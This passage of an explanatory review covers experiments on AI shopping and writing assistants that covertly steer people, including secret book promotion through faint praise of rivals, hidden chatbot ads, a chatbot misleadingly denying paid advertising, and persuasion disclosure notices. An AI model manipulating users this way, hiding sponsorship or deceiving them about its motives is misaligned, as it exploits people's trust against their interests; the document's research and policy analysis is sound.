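| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Asking for independent advice was the least effective request, and it did not lower the rate at all with two of the open models. Maier and colleagues emphasise the neutral table, but the request for it also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. In the open models this rule worked nearly as well without a table, so most of the improvement may come from the customer stating exactly what he wants, which a bargain hunter would do without suspecting anyone.

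An operator's instructions were less dependable. When Wu and colleagues added a line to the system prompt telling models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more, often over 90 per cent of the time. A shop that promises to put its customers first would therefore need to test whether its AI assistant does so.

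The cheapest-flight rule works because the two flights are nearly interchangeable and their prices are visible. The man shopping for a jacket cares about warmth, fit and how long the seams will last, and he relies on the AI assistant to tell him about these. He can ask for a table, but the AI assistant chooses which jackets and features go into it.

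## Experiments in which an AI assistant's help carried hidden influence

The tests on sponsored flights had only fictional customers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 real people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each participant used either a search page or an AI assistant to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, and expected to receive it afterwards. The average price was $7.40.

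The researchers' software picked a fifth of the displayed books at random and treated them as sponsored, although no publisher had paid. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books were on average as good as the others, and a participant unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20 per cent of the time.

### Five ways to promote a book

The five versions of the shop differed in how they promoted the sponsored books.

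| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | They came first on each page of results, without a label | 22.4% |
| Chat placement | An AI assistant showed five books at a time, the sponsored one first, with neutral catalogue descriptions | 26.8% |
| Active persuasion | The assistant wrote its own descriptions to steer people to the sponsored book, and kept the sponsorship secret | 61.2% |
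| Labelled persuasion | The assistant tried just as hard, but participants read a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Subtle persuasion | The assistant kept the sponsorship secret and also tried to avoid looking biased | 40.7% |

As Salvi and colleagues write, the rate under active persuasion was nearly three times the rate under search placement. But search placement had little effect, since its rate of 22.4 per cent was not reliably different from chance. Replacing the search page with a chat raised the rate by only 4.4 percentage points, which could be random variation.

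The large jump came when the assistant was instructed to persuade. Out of 100 people using the chat, about 27 chose a sponsored book when the descriptions were neutral, and 61 did under active persuasion. If active persuasion put nobody off a sponsored book, it changed the choice of 34 of the 73 people who would otherwise have chosen another book, or nearly half. Subtle persuasion changed the choice of about 14.

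The label and warning seem to have helped a little, if at all. The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with them than without them, but the uncertainty range runs from 15.2 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The researchers had planned the groups, of about 400 people each, to detect differences of around 10 points, so they could easily have missed an effect of 5 points.

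Another reason for caution about the label's effect is that participants were not randomly assigned between active and labelled persuasion. Salvi and colleagues tested the search, chat placement and active persuasion versions in January 2026, and the labelled and subtle versions in a separate experiment between 9 and 11 February. The second experiment began on the day advertisements first appeared in ChatGPT, so some participants may have been thinking about AI advertising. However, the experiments were only three weeks apart and recruited people in the same way.

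Salvi and colleagues tested each chat version with five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b) and found no reliable differences between the models. Only about 80 people used each model in each version, so the study could have missed moderate differences. Wu and colleagues had found large differences between models when the system prompt only suggested a preference for a sponsor. Salvi and colleagues used a much blunter prompt, which instructed the model to "strongly nudge the user to select sponsored products". In the two secret versions, they added that participants had consented to deception. A shop could put the same claim in its own system prompt, but it would be false.

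### Faint praise for the other books

Salvi and colleagues sorted what the assistants wrote into eleven tactics, six that promote a book and five that disparage one. Three AI models then labelled every description, and a tactic counted only if all three agreed. The labels closely matched those of two human annotators.

In an invented example of these tactics, a reader asks for a novel set at sea and mentions that she loved *Moby-Dick*. The assistant calls the sponsored book an unforgettable voyage that could have been written for her. It describes a second book as "a historical novel about a ship". It says a third is beautifully written, though some readers find the middle slow.

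Under active persuasion, the assistants described sponsored books with superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often than other books. They linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often. They attached caveats or warnings to the other books 55 points more often and described them flatly 42 points more often. Outright false claims in favour of a sponsored book were rare, at 3 points.

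Conversations that used caveats and flat descriptions more one-sidedly were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, and these links were stronger than for any kind of praise. This doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices. The assistants chose their own tactics, and they may have replied differently to readers who were already interested in the sponsored book. Superlatives were also so common that the researchers had few conversations without them for comparison.

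If running down the alternatives does persuade people, their persuasion knowledge is poorly suited to detecting it. Most shoppers know that advertisements overpraise products, and may discount a word like "unforgettable" out of habit. But a mild reservation about a different book looks like the opposite of selling, and shoppers may even take it as a sign of honesty, as they might when a shop assistant criticises a cheap jacket to sell an expensive one. To notice the tactic, a shopper would have to compare the descriptions and ask why four of the five books sounded dull.

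The assistants in the subtle version softened these tactics. The gap in personal appeals fell from 65 points to 33, and the gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 to 8. The subtle prompt asked for descriptions of similar length, but those of sponsored books were still 29 words longer than the others, compared with 67 words longer under active persuasion. The differences in tactics and style statistically account for nearly all of the 20.5 points by which subtle persuasion fell short of active persuasion.

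### Noticing the bias and naming the book

After the shopping task, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. People who said yes saw a list of the books from their session and ticked the ones the system had seemed to favour. Their score was the share of ticked books that were sponsored, and people who said no scored zero.

| Version | Reported any bias | Correct ticks among people who reported bias | Overall score |
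|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Subtle persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The overall score is roughly the product of the two columns before it. Under active persuasion, 0.223 × 0.801 is 0.179, or about 18 per cent. The score is low because 78 per cent of shoppers reported no bias, and the researchers never asked them to name a book. Those who noticed a bias named the right book four times out of five. The overall score therefore doesn't measure how many shoppers could tell which book the assistant was pushing. Many of those who reported no bias might have answered correctly if asked which book the assistant seemed keenest on.

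Most participants got no further than recognition in the four steps from suspicion to coping. They may have had all the evidence they needed on the screen. The assistant was visibly enthusiastic about one book, but perhaps they took this as a sign that the book suited their request.

Some of the people who reported bias were probably guessing. In the search version, 11.7 per cent reported it, and their ticks were hardly more accurate than chance (20 per cent). If about as many people would report bias whatever they had seen, active persuasion alerted only another 11 in 100.

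The question about bias may also have missed people who recognised the promotion. Participants in the labelled version read that the chatbot would promote some products and then saw prominent labels on those products, yet 60 per cent of them reported no bias. Some may have overlooked both notices. Others may not have counted a labelled advertisement as bias, just as a reader would not call a newspaper biased for running a car advertisement. Salvi and colleagues suspect something similar, that people noticed the labels but did not connect them to the way the chatbot argued. Answering "no" therefore does not always mean that a person failed to recognise persuasion, and this could apply to the unlabelled versions too.

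### Whether trust explains the low detection

People who use an AI assistant as a helpful tool might miss its bias because they trust it. The bookshop results fit this explanation but are only weak evidence for it.

Detection was even lower on the search page, where nobody was giving advice. However, the search page also lacked the gushing descriptions that could reveal bias in active persuasion. Search placement is better compared with chat placement, since both moved sponsored books to the front without praising them. If the chat itself made people less wary, fewer of them should have reported bias there than on the search page. The rates were 10.7 per cent in the chat and 11.7 per cent on the search page, a difference well within chance.

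That comparison is also a weak test. Placement gave people so little to notice that almost all the reports in both versions may have been guesses, and more trust could not have reduced their number much. People may also trust a search page about as much as they trust an AI assistant, since both seem to answer a request mechanically.

Salvi and colleagues asked about trust only before the task. Participants rated statements, including one about whether they generally trusted AI systems to give useful recommendations, and their attitude to AI averaged 3.52 on a five-point scale. About three-quarters used an AI assistant at least a few times a week. The researchers did not try to make some participants trust the assistant more than others, so the experiment cannot show how trust affects suspicion.

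The subtle version of the assistant raised less suspicion, but the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell by a third. If people had followed the assistant mainly because they suspected nothing, the subtle version should have kept most of its influence. What the assistant wrote evidently mattered a great deal. Similarly, Boissin and colleagues found that arguments against conspiracy theories worked as well when people thought they came from a human as when they thought they came from an AI.

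A shop therefore has to trade influence against secrecy. Compared with chat placement, active persuasion won about 34 more choices per 100 people and led about 12 more people to report bias. Subtle persuasion won about 14 more choices and led about 4 more people to report bias. In each case, the assistant changed roughly three choices for every extra report. The figure of 4 is too uncertain to rely on, but it suggests that the subtle assistant may have escaped notice largely because it persuaded less.

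### Keeping the book after learning the truth

Participants could then keep their book or take a $1 bonus. In a pilot test, almost everyone had preferred $2 to a book. After participants chose, Salvi and colleagues explained the purpose of the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let them choose again.

| Version | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the explanation | Book-keepers who switched to cash |
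|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 of 133 |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 of 122 |
| Active persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 of 152 |
| Labelled persuasion | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 of 155 |
| Subtle persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 of 154 |

A few people in each group switched the other way, from cash to the book.

The first column shows no reliable differences. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuaded participants had come to want their books and had not just given in to pressure. This seems right as far as it goes, but the test was easy for the assistant because the sponsored book was picked at random from the five it found that best matched each request. A reader who was steered to that book still got something close to what she had asked for. The sponsored flights in Wu and colleagues' tests cost far more than the alternative, and a traveller who bought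 one might feel differently on seeing the other price. Most people in every group of the bookshop experiment also preferred a dollar to their book, so few felt strongly about their choice, sponsored or not.

After the explanation, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion version and by 1.2 points in the search version, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people may lose trust formed in a conversation especially quickly once they learn of a commercial motive.

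A simpler possible explanation is that far more people in the persuasion versions had a sponsored book to regret. Suppose that only people with sponsored books switched to cash, and that they had been as likely as anyone else to keep their book at first. Under active persuasion, about 93 of the 152 people who first kept their book would have had a sponsored one, and the 26 who switched would be 28 per cent of them. On the search page, about 30 of the 133 would have had one, and the 10 who switched would be a third of them. On these assumptions, people were no more likely to give up a book that a chatbot had persuaded them to choose than one that a search page had listed first. The numbers are small and the assumptions may be wrong, but the 5-point drop alone doesn't show that chatbots provoke a stronger reaction.

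It does show that some people cared. The labelled group reacted as strongly as the other persuasion groups, although they already knew about the sponsorship. They seem to have learned something from the explanation that the label had not made clear, perhaps that the chatbot had been trying to change their minds.

The participants weren't spending their own money, and the researchers had asked them not to look up the books elsewhere. A real shopper can read a review, though many wouldn't bother for a $7 novel. The experiment also covered only a single session of a few minutes. Somebody who uses the same assistant for a year might notice a pattern in its recommendations, or might trust it more each time a book turns out well.

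### Advertisements inside useful answers

People in the bookshop knew that they were shopping, but people who ask a chatbot for a meal plan have less reason to suspect that they are being sold something. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested advertisements in this setting. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Interactive, Mobile, Wearable and Ubiquitous Technologies* in December 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*, but the figures here are from the 2024 preprint.

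The University of Michigan researchers built a website that looked like ChatGPT and told 179 participants that they were assessing the chatbot's personality. Participants did three assigned tasks, which covered creative writing (such as a story), planning (such as a week's meals), and work documents (such as a cover letter). They then did a task of their own and used the chatbot freely for a few minutes. Most had used ChatGPT before.

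Out of the participants' sight, a model inferred each person's age, occupation, interests and personality from the conversation. The system matched the topic to a product from a list of more than 6,500 and prompted the chatbot to work that product into its answer. One group saw no advertisements, and another saw them without a label. For the third group, the chatbot added a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of every answer that contained an advertisement. Half of each group used GPT-4o and the rest used the older GPT-3.5.

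Advertising came up about eight times in a typical conversation, and in the groups with advertisements between 67 and 88 per cent of participants noticed products or brands in the answers. Fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant remembered seeing the course provider Coursera and the networking site LinkedIn, but assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. In Campbell and Kirmani's terms, this participant had attention to spare, but no ulterior motive came readily to mind.

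The label did not make everyone aware of that motive. About half of the people who could have seen it (29) said they had not noticed it, and only 4 clicked on it. The preprint's introduction reports the same proportion as people who "did not notice any ads", but the detailed results show that the figure refers to the label. The difference matters because a person can miss the link in the corner and still think the chatbot sounds like a salesman. The preprint's six groups also add up to 176 people rather than the stated 179.

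Participants rated the chatbot before anyone mentioned advertising. With GPT-4o, people who saw unlabelled advertisements gave the highest ratings for credibility, helpfulness, convincingness and relevance. People who saw labelled advertisements gave lower ratings, but they still rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful than people who saw no advertisements did.

The chatbot's higher credibility ratings with advertising most likely came from the named products and web links that the advertisements added to otherwise general answers. Some participants mistook the links for references. One wrote that the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources." An unpaid link to a useful website might have raised the ratings just as much. The study had no group that saw such links, so it can't separate the appeal of hidden advertising from the appeal of a specific suggestion. Each combination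 of model and advertising also had only about 30 people.

When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade a smaller model's answers on a test of conversation, the version with advertisements scored lower in all eight categories, so the extra detail did not make the answers better by every standard. The test involved a different model and no human readers, but the result is consistent with participants mistaking an advertisement for evidence of research.

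Participants' opinions became more negative once the questionnaire asked about products and advertising. They called the practice manipulative and intrusive, and 22 said it had reduced their trust in the chatbot. As in the Ipsos survey, people objected when a researcher raised the subject, but many of these participants had just read several advertisements without objecting.

Most participants who became suspicious during the tasks asked the chatbot about it. About 18 typed a question or complaint about advertising into the chat, several times as many as clicked on the label. When one asked whether the chatbot had been paid to advertise, it denied this, and the participant later described the denial as technically true but misleading. Telling the chatbot to stop worked better, at least with GPT-4o, which usually dropped the products, while GPT-3.5 often kept inserting them.

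One complaint was about a teacher's cover letter. The chatbot had written that the applicant enjoyed design projects and made classroom materials with "platforms like Canva", a commercial design service. If the applicant had sent the letter, they would have been recommending Canva to a school.

### Writing assistants that take a side

A writing assistant can introduce an opinion into someone's text in the same way. It suggests the next few words as a person types, which the person can accept, edit or ignore. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues studied people who wrote about social media with an assistant that favoured one side of the debate, and found that the writers' own opinions shifted. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues reported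 that biased suggestions also shifted attitudes on other public questions.

Jakesch and colleagues considered the harm to participants minimal. They wrote that the change of opinion was "likely transient, inconsequential", and no greater than the changes produced by ordinary advertising on television and the web. That comparison is not entirely reassuring, because viewers usually know when they are watching an advertisement. Their assessment was also a judgement about research ethics, not a measurement of how long the effect lasted. They contacted participants afterwards to explain the experiment and offer a balanced overview of the arguments about social media, which 1,469 people completed.

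*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how such suggestions could change what people think. It reports that writers who use an AI assistant spend less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on evaluating and developing the ideas on the screen. The paper calls this reactive writing and holds that it works the same way whether the assistant's bias is explicit or implicit. It also cites earlier research in which suggestions made people's writing more positive or changed how they described themselves.

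A woman writing on her own about whether social media is good for society might think of her sister in Canada, whom she talks to every day, and of her nephew, who is on his phone until two in the morning. But if an AI assistant suggests, "Social media helps people stay in touch with family," she might check this against her experience, find it true and add a sentence about her sister. The next suggestion, about small businesses, also seems true. By the end she has written a fair account of the benefits without thinking of her nephew.

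Every sentence in her text may be accurate, and she may have checked carefully whether each suggestion was true, but the influence came from which suggestions she saw. As with Häubl and Murray's recommender, persuasion knowledge gives her little help, because nobody has made a claim to her or asked her to agree with anything, and the words are now partly her own.

This also suggests why a warning might be hard for her to use. Distraction removed the effect of warnings in Wood and Quinn's studies, and even if she knows her assistant is biased, she still has to think of her nephew while she is busy judging a suggestion about small businesses. A warning after she has finished may send her looking for what she left out, but by then she has made the other side's case in her own words and with her own examples, which may be harder to discount than a stranger's advertisement.

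### Choice, opinion, noticing and trust

Each of these studies tested a different part of the claim that AI assistants influence people without their knowledge.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | How a shop promoted books at random | Choice of a book, choice between the book and $1, whether people noticed bias |
| Tang and colleagues | Whether a chatbot's answers contained advertisements, with or without a label | Ratings of the chatbot, stated trust, whether people noticed products and the label |
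| Jakesch and colleagues | Which side a writing assistant took | Writers' opinions |

How people rate an adviser is a poor guide to whether they follow its advice. Tang and colleagues found that people shown a label rated the chatbot lower than people who weren't, but more than half of the people in the labelled version of the bookshop still chose a sponsored book. The split was starker in Sah and colleagues' study, where people trusted advisers less after a disclosure but followed their bad advice more often.

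Most of the bookshop's customers did not report any bias, but that does not show they would have chosen differently if they had. The closest test is the labelled version, which raised reports of bias by 18 points and lowered sponsored choices by 6, though the size of that drop is uncertain. Some people may see that an assistant is promoting a book and still choose it because it appeals to them.

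## AI labels compared with disclosure of persuasive intent

The warning in the bookshop told shoppers that the assistant would promote some products, and a label marked which ones. Shoppers still had to work out that the assistant's descriptions were slanted. An intent disclosure goes further by telling people what a system has been instructed to make them believe or do. The European Union's AI Act requires chatbot providers to use an identity label, which tells people only that they are dealing with an AI.

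Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested both kinds of notice on the same chatbot.

### One chatbot and three notices

The experiment ran from 26 to 31 July 2026 with 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, chatted about it with an OpenAI model for two to six rounds, and then rated it again. The researchers introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts, studies and expert opinion, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.

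About a third of the participants saw no notice. Before the chat, another third saw a card that carried the EU's "AI generated" badge and said their conversation partner was an AI chatbot, not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat.

The remaining participants saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. It included the sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion," the position the chatbot would argue for, the fact that it had been told to hide its aim, a word-for-word quotation of the first part of its instructions, and a description of the kind of evidence it would use. The server that ran the chatbot had no record of which notice each participant had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt to the notice.

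| | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average move towards the chatbot's position, in points | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Participants who openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label changed persuasion by 0.06 points after adjustment for people's starting opinions. Before the experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided to treat two results as equivalent if they differed by less than 3.7 points, and the data ruled out a difference of more than about 2.1 points in either direction. This is stronger evidence of little or no effect than the bookshop's result for its label, which did not rule out a moderate effect.

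The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone, with an uncertainty range of 4.4 to 9.3 points. People who had been shown the chatbot's instructions were still persuaded about half as much as those who saw only the label. Only 79 per cent of them remembered the disclosure at the end. If the disclosure affected only those who remembered it, it reduced persuasion among them by about 8.6 points.

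The estimated effect was negative for all 60 policies. This is good evidence of an effect across the set but weak evidence about any particular policy, because only about 25 people discussed each one and the statistical method pulls each policy's estimate towards the overall average.

### Why the AI label made no difference

The AI label gave nearly all participants information they already had. When asked whom they had talked with, 98 to 99 per cent of every group said an AI chatbot, including the group that saw no notice. Almost 30 per cent of the group without a notice mistakenly remembered an AI label. Participants had noticed the real label, since 98 per cent of those who saw only the AI label recalled it.

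An AI label can fail to reduce persuasion even when it tells people something new. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest read nothing about the author. Without a label, only 31 per cent thought an AI had written the message, while 39 per cent thought a person had and the others were unsure.

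The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with an uncertainty range from 1.7 points less persuasion to 2.0 points more. Because 95 per cent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, the label must have corrected or settled many people's beliefs about who wrote the messages without affecting how much they agreed with them.

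This is likely because identifying the author did not tell readers the motive behind the message. Someone who learns that an AI wrote an argument for paying student athletes still doesn't know who wanted it written or why. The tool hypothesis would predict this. But the label also described the AI as an expert, which may have raised its credibility enough to hide a loss of trust in AI. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that a plainer label might have a different effect.

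Earlier research on AI labels had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. But people can call an argument unpersuasive and still move towards its conclusion, so Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after the message.

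Labels on pictures do seem to work. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on social media posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood because a camera was there, but an AI-generated picture doesn't provide that evidence. The strength of an argument about student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

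### What the intent disclosure changed

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants gave their second opinion of the policy, then answered questions about the conversation and the campaign. The table shows what changed when the intent disclosure was added to the AI label.

| Measure | Change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Persuasion knowledge, such as awareness that the chatbot was trying to persuade | +0.49 |
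| Feeling that the chatbot tried to manipulate them | +0.36 |
| Counterarguing | +0.31 |
| Anger | +0.11 (not reliable) |
| Warmth towards the chatbot | -0.22 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods | -0.24 |
| Support for penalties against the campaign | +0.28 |

People who saw the intent disclosure argued back more and felt more manipulated, but they were hardly angrier. Reactance, the response to a threat to one's freedom, usually combines anger with counterarguing, so these results fit the persuasion knowledge model better than reactance. Open disagreement in the chat transcripts roughly doubled, which supports the questionnaire results. They also stayed in the conversation slightly longer, so they did not resist by leaving.

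The persuasion knowledge result is less informative than its size suggests. Participants had read on a card that the chatbot would try to change their opinion, and a later questionnaire asked whether they had been aware of this attempt. Anyone who remembered the card could say yes without having thought about persuasion during the chat. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr treat the measure as exploratory and note that they took it after participants gave their second opinion, so it can't establish that greater awareness caused the resistance.

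People who saw no notice averaged about 4.6 for persuasion knowledge on a scale from 1 to 7, which is above the midpoint, and the intent disclosure raised this by only 0.57. The campaign framing may have alerted them to the persuasion, or the questions may have done so afterwards. Either way, the disclosure probably did more than reveal an attempt to persuade, because it also told people that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim, which is a reason to doubt its honesty.

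The researchers tested the disclosure as a package, so they can't say how much of the effect came from the line about concealment. If that line contributed much, disclosure would work less well for a company that had never told its chatbot to hide anything, because its notice would have no such line. Companies could also easily make their notices milder by deleting the instruction to conceal from their chatbots' instructions.

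Some of the drop in persuasion may have occurred because participants didn't want to look gullible. They answered the same three questions about the policy before and after the chat, and a person who had just read that a chatbot wanted to change her opinion may have repeated her first answer for that reason. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not ask again weeks later, so the experiment can't show whether the resistance lasted.

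The experiment also used policies on which an earlier study had found AI especially persuasive, and it tested only one model with one style of argument. The effect could weaken as people get used to the notice. Participants had to complete at least two rounds of chat, whereas a voter at home could read the notice and close the window.

The campaign framing is the most important limit on applying these results to AI assistants. People knew that the chatbot had approached them on behalf of someone with a cause, as a canvasser does. Disclosing persuasive intent might have a larger effect on users of an ordinary assistant, because it would surprise them more. But the effect might also be smaller, because they would have asked for the assistant's help and might still want it.

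### Why the bookshop's notice did less

The intent disclosure removed 54 per cent of the campaign chatbot's influence compared with no notice, while the bookshop's warning and label removed 17 per cent. The bookshop result was not statistically significant. Active persuasion there raised sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points over neutral descriptions, and the warning and label reduced that increase by 5.7 points.

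The bookshop's notice could have removed up to 44 per cent of the assistant's influence, or added to it, while the intent disclosure could have removed 35 to 73 per cent. These uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, so chance could explain part of the difference, though probably not all of it.

The results are closer when measured by how much each notice reduced persuasion. The intent disclosure had an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. An effect of that size would have lowered sponsored choices in the bookshop by about 10 points, from 61 to 51 per cent, and the bookshop experiment was too small to rule that out. The bookshop assistant was also more persuasive to begin with, so the same reduction would have left more of its influence in place.

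Wording could be one reason for any difference in strength between the two notices. Participants in the policy experiment learned which position the chatbot would defend and how. The bookshop's label identified the sponsored book, but much of the assistant's slant was in its faint praise for the four unlabeled books.

Other evidence supports this explanation. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held an economic misconception. They discussed it with ChatGPT, which argued for the view of most academic economists. Participants were less persuaded after reading that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed than after reading a general notice about bias in no particular direction. But the general notice also said that AI companies try to correct bias, which may have reassured people.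 In Wood and Quinn's forewarning studies, telling people about a speaker's intent added nothing to telling them his topic and position.

The bookshop assistant could also comment on its label. It was instructed to disclose sponsorship whenever it mentioned a sponsored book, and Salvi and colleagues found that it sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. A shopper might then think that a book labelled "Sponsored" had been selected on merit. The campaign chatbot could not explain away its notice, because it had no information that the notice existed.

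Someone who distrusts a chatbot's case for a policy can return to her earlier opinion, but a shopper who distrusts the praise for a book has no earlier choice to return to and still has to pick something. The sponsored book still has the longest description and the clearest link to her tastes. Even if the label lowers her opinion of it, she may prefer it to four books she knows little about.

The shopper also had little reason to resist, since the sponsored book was on average as good as the others. Even if she understood the label perfectly, she could reasonably buy the book anyway, so the label could inform her without changing her choice. Resistance would benefit shoppers more if the sponsored product were worse or more expensive, as the sponsored flights were.

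People's response may also depend on whether the AI helps them. The campaign chatbot offered participants arguments they had not asked for, while the bookshop assistant searched a large catalogue for them. People who used an assistant rated their experience higher than people who used the search page. Similarly, a customer may follow a shop assistant to the right shelf even if he knows she earns commission, because he doesn't want to search the whole shop himself.

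The two experiments differ in all these ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Changing one feature of the bookshop at a time could test the explanations separately.

| Possible reason the notice did little | Change to the bookshop | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It was too vague | Show shoppers the assistant's instructions | Far fewer choose sponsored books |
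| The assistant explained it away | Keep the assistant unaware of the label | The label works better |
| Shoppers had to choose something | Have them rate every book before choosing | The label lowers ratings more than choices |
| They lost nothing by following the advice | Make sponsored books cost $5 more | The label begins to change choices |
| They needed the help | Put an unbiased search page beside the chat | Shoppers who see the notice switch to it |

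The price test is the most urgent for consumer protection. The weak result in the bookshop is fairly harmless if warned shoppers ignore a label only when the sponsored book is as good as the rest. If they also ignore it when the book costs $5 more, the label fails to protect them from overpaying.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context (Lexology, *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*). Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add this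 marking, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July. They are not legally binding, but national authorities will use them as their main reference when enforcing the law. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) describes the purpose as helping people recognise AI and reducing the risk of deception and manipulation.

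An identity label can prevent one kind of deception, in which a company passes off a chatbot as a person. But a company could argue that its chatbot is obviously an AI and needs no notice, and the policy experiment suggests that people would usually know. The duty to identify a chatbot does not cover its operator's instructions. The bookshop's most persuasive assistant, which kept its sponsors secret, could meet this duty in full because shoppers knew they were using an AI. Other rules cover advertising disclosure, and Salvi and colleagues modelled their warning and label on existing standards for online shops.

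Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider Regulation 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising, a better model. As they describe it, political advertisements must be identified as such and name their sponsors. An advertiser that uses personal data to choose who sees an advertisement must also tell recipients the main criteria and logic behind the selection. Readers therefore learn who is trying to influence them and why they were shown the advertisement.

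The regulation does not govern AI chatbots, and the experiment did not test the regulation's requirements. All three groups heard that a campaign was behind the conversation, so the results can't show the effect of naming a sponsor. The successful notice showed people the chatbot's instructions, which goes beyond naming a sponsor or explaining how an advertiser selected its audience.

### Who could check a stated intent

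In the experiment, the disclosure was true because the researchers wrote both the instructions and the notice. A company would also write both, but it would have a reason to make the notice sound harmless. A shop might say that its assistant "helps you discover our partners' products" when it has instructed the assistant to disparage all other products. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

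Users can't do the checking themselves, because they don't see the system prompt and can't rely on the assistant to describe it. Salvi and colleagues told all their assistants to refuse to recite or summarise their instructions, and a real shop could do the same. Publishing the whole prompt would help experts, but the bookshop's prompts were several hundred words long, mostly about how to search the catalogue. A shopper looking for a $7 novel is unlikely to read that, so someone would still have to write a summary and someone else would have to check it.

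An inspector with legal powers could compare the notice with the prompt. Salvi and colleagues call for independent audits of both system prompts and behaviour. Auditing prompts alone would not be enough, because a company can change a prompt in minutes, and the one inspected in March may not be in use in April. Influence can also come from training, or from software that puts sponsored products first before the assistant responds, and neither would appear in the prompt. Models also don't always follow their prompts, as Wu and colleagues found when they told GPT-5.1 to put travellers first.

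Outsiders can test an AI assistant without seeing its instructions by sending it hundreds of similar requests and counting how often it favours a sponsor, as Wu and colleagues did. This could expose an assistant that claims to be neutral but recommends one brand 80 per cent of the time. Bias that affects only certain users is harder to expose, because testers would need to think of posing as those users. Even a clear preference doesn't prove that the assistant was told to favour a brand, since that brand's product may be the best one.

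Salvi and colleagues also suggest separating the part of a system that makes recommendations from the company's commercial aims, or restricting the persuasive techniques that shopping assistants may use. A ban on disparaging competing products, for example, would protect customers who never read a notice. But inspectors would have to decide whether a comment about a book, such as "some readers find the middle slow", was a sales tactic or a fair warning.

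### The cost of suspicion

An intent disclosure can also make people resist good advice. A health ministry might use a chatbot to explain a vaccine and disclose that it wants people to accept the vaccine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that this notice would make the chatbot less persuasive and lead people to think worse of the ministry's methods, even if everything the chatbot said was correct. They raise this as a trade-off for governments and other institutions that want to inform the public.

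DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warning people about a chatbot's political bias can make them less likely to give up misconceptions. They instructed the chatbot to remain truthful while arguing against misconceptions such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, 34 per cent of participants gave up their misconception entirely, compared with 22 per cent after the strongest warning of political bias. Overall, that warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent.

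Democrats and Republicans were each warned that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. The data can't lean both ways, so at least one group received a misleading warning, yet the warning still made people argue more. A politician or a rival company could therefore weaken an honest assistant's influence by accusing it of bias. The strongest warning also slightly lowered people's trust in AI chatbots generally and their willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again.

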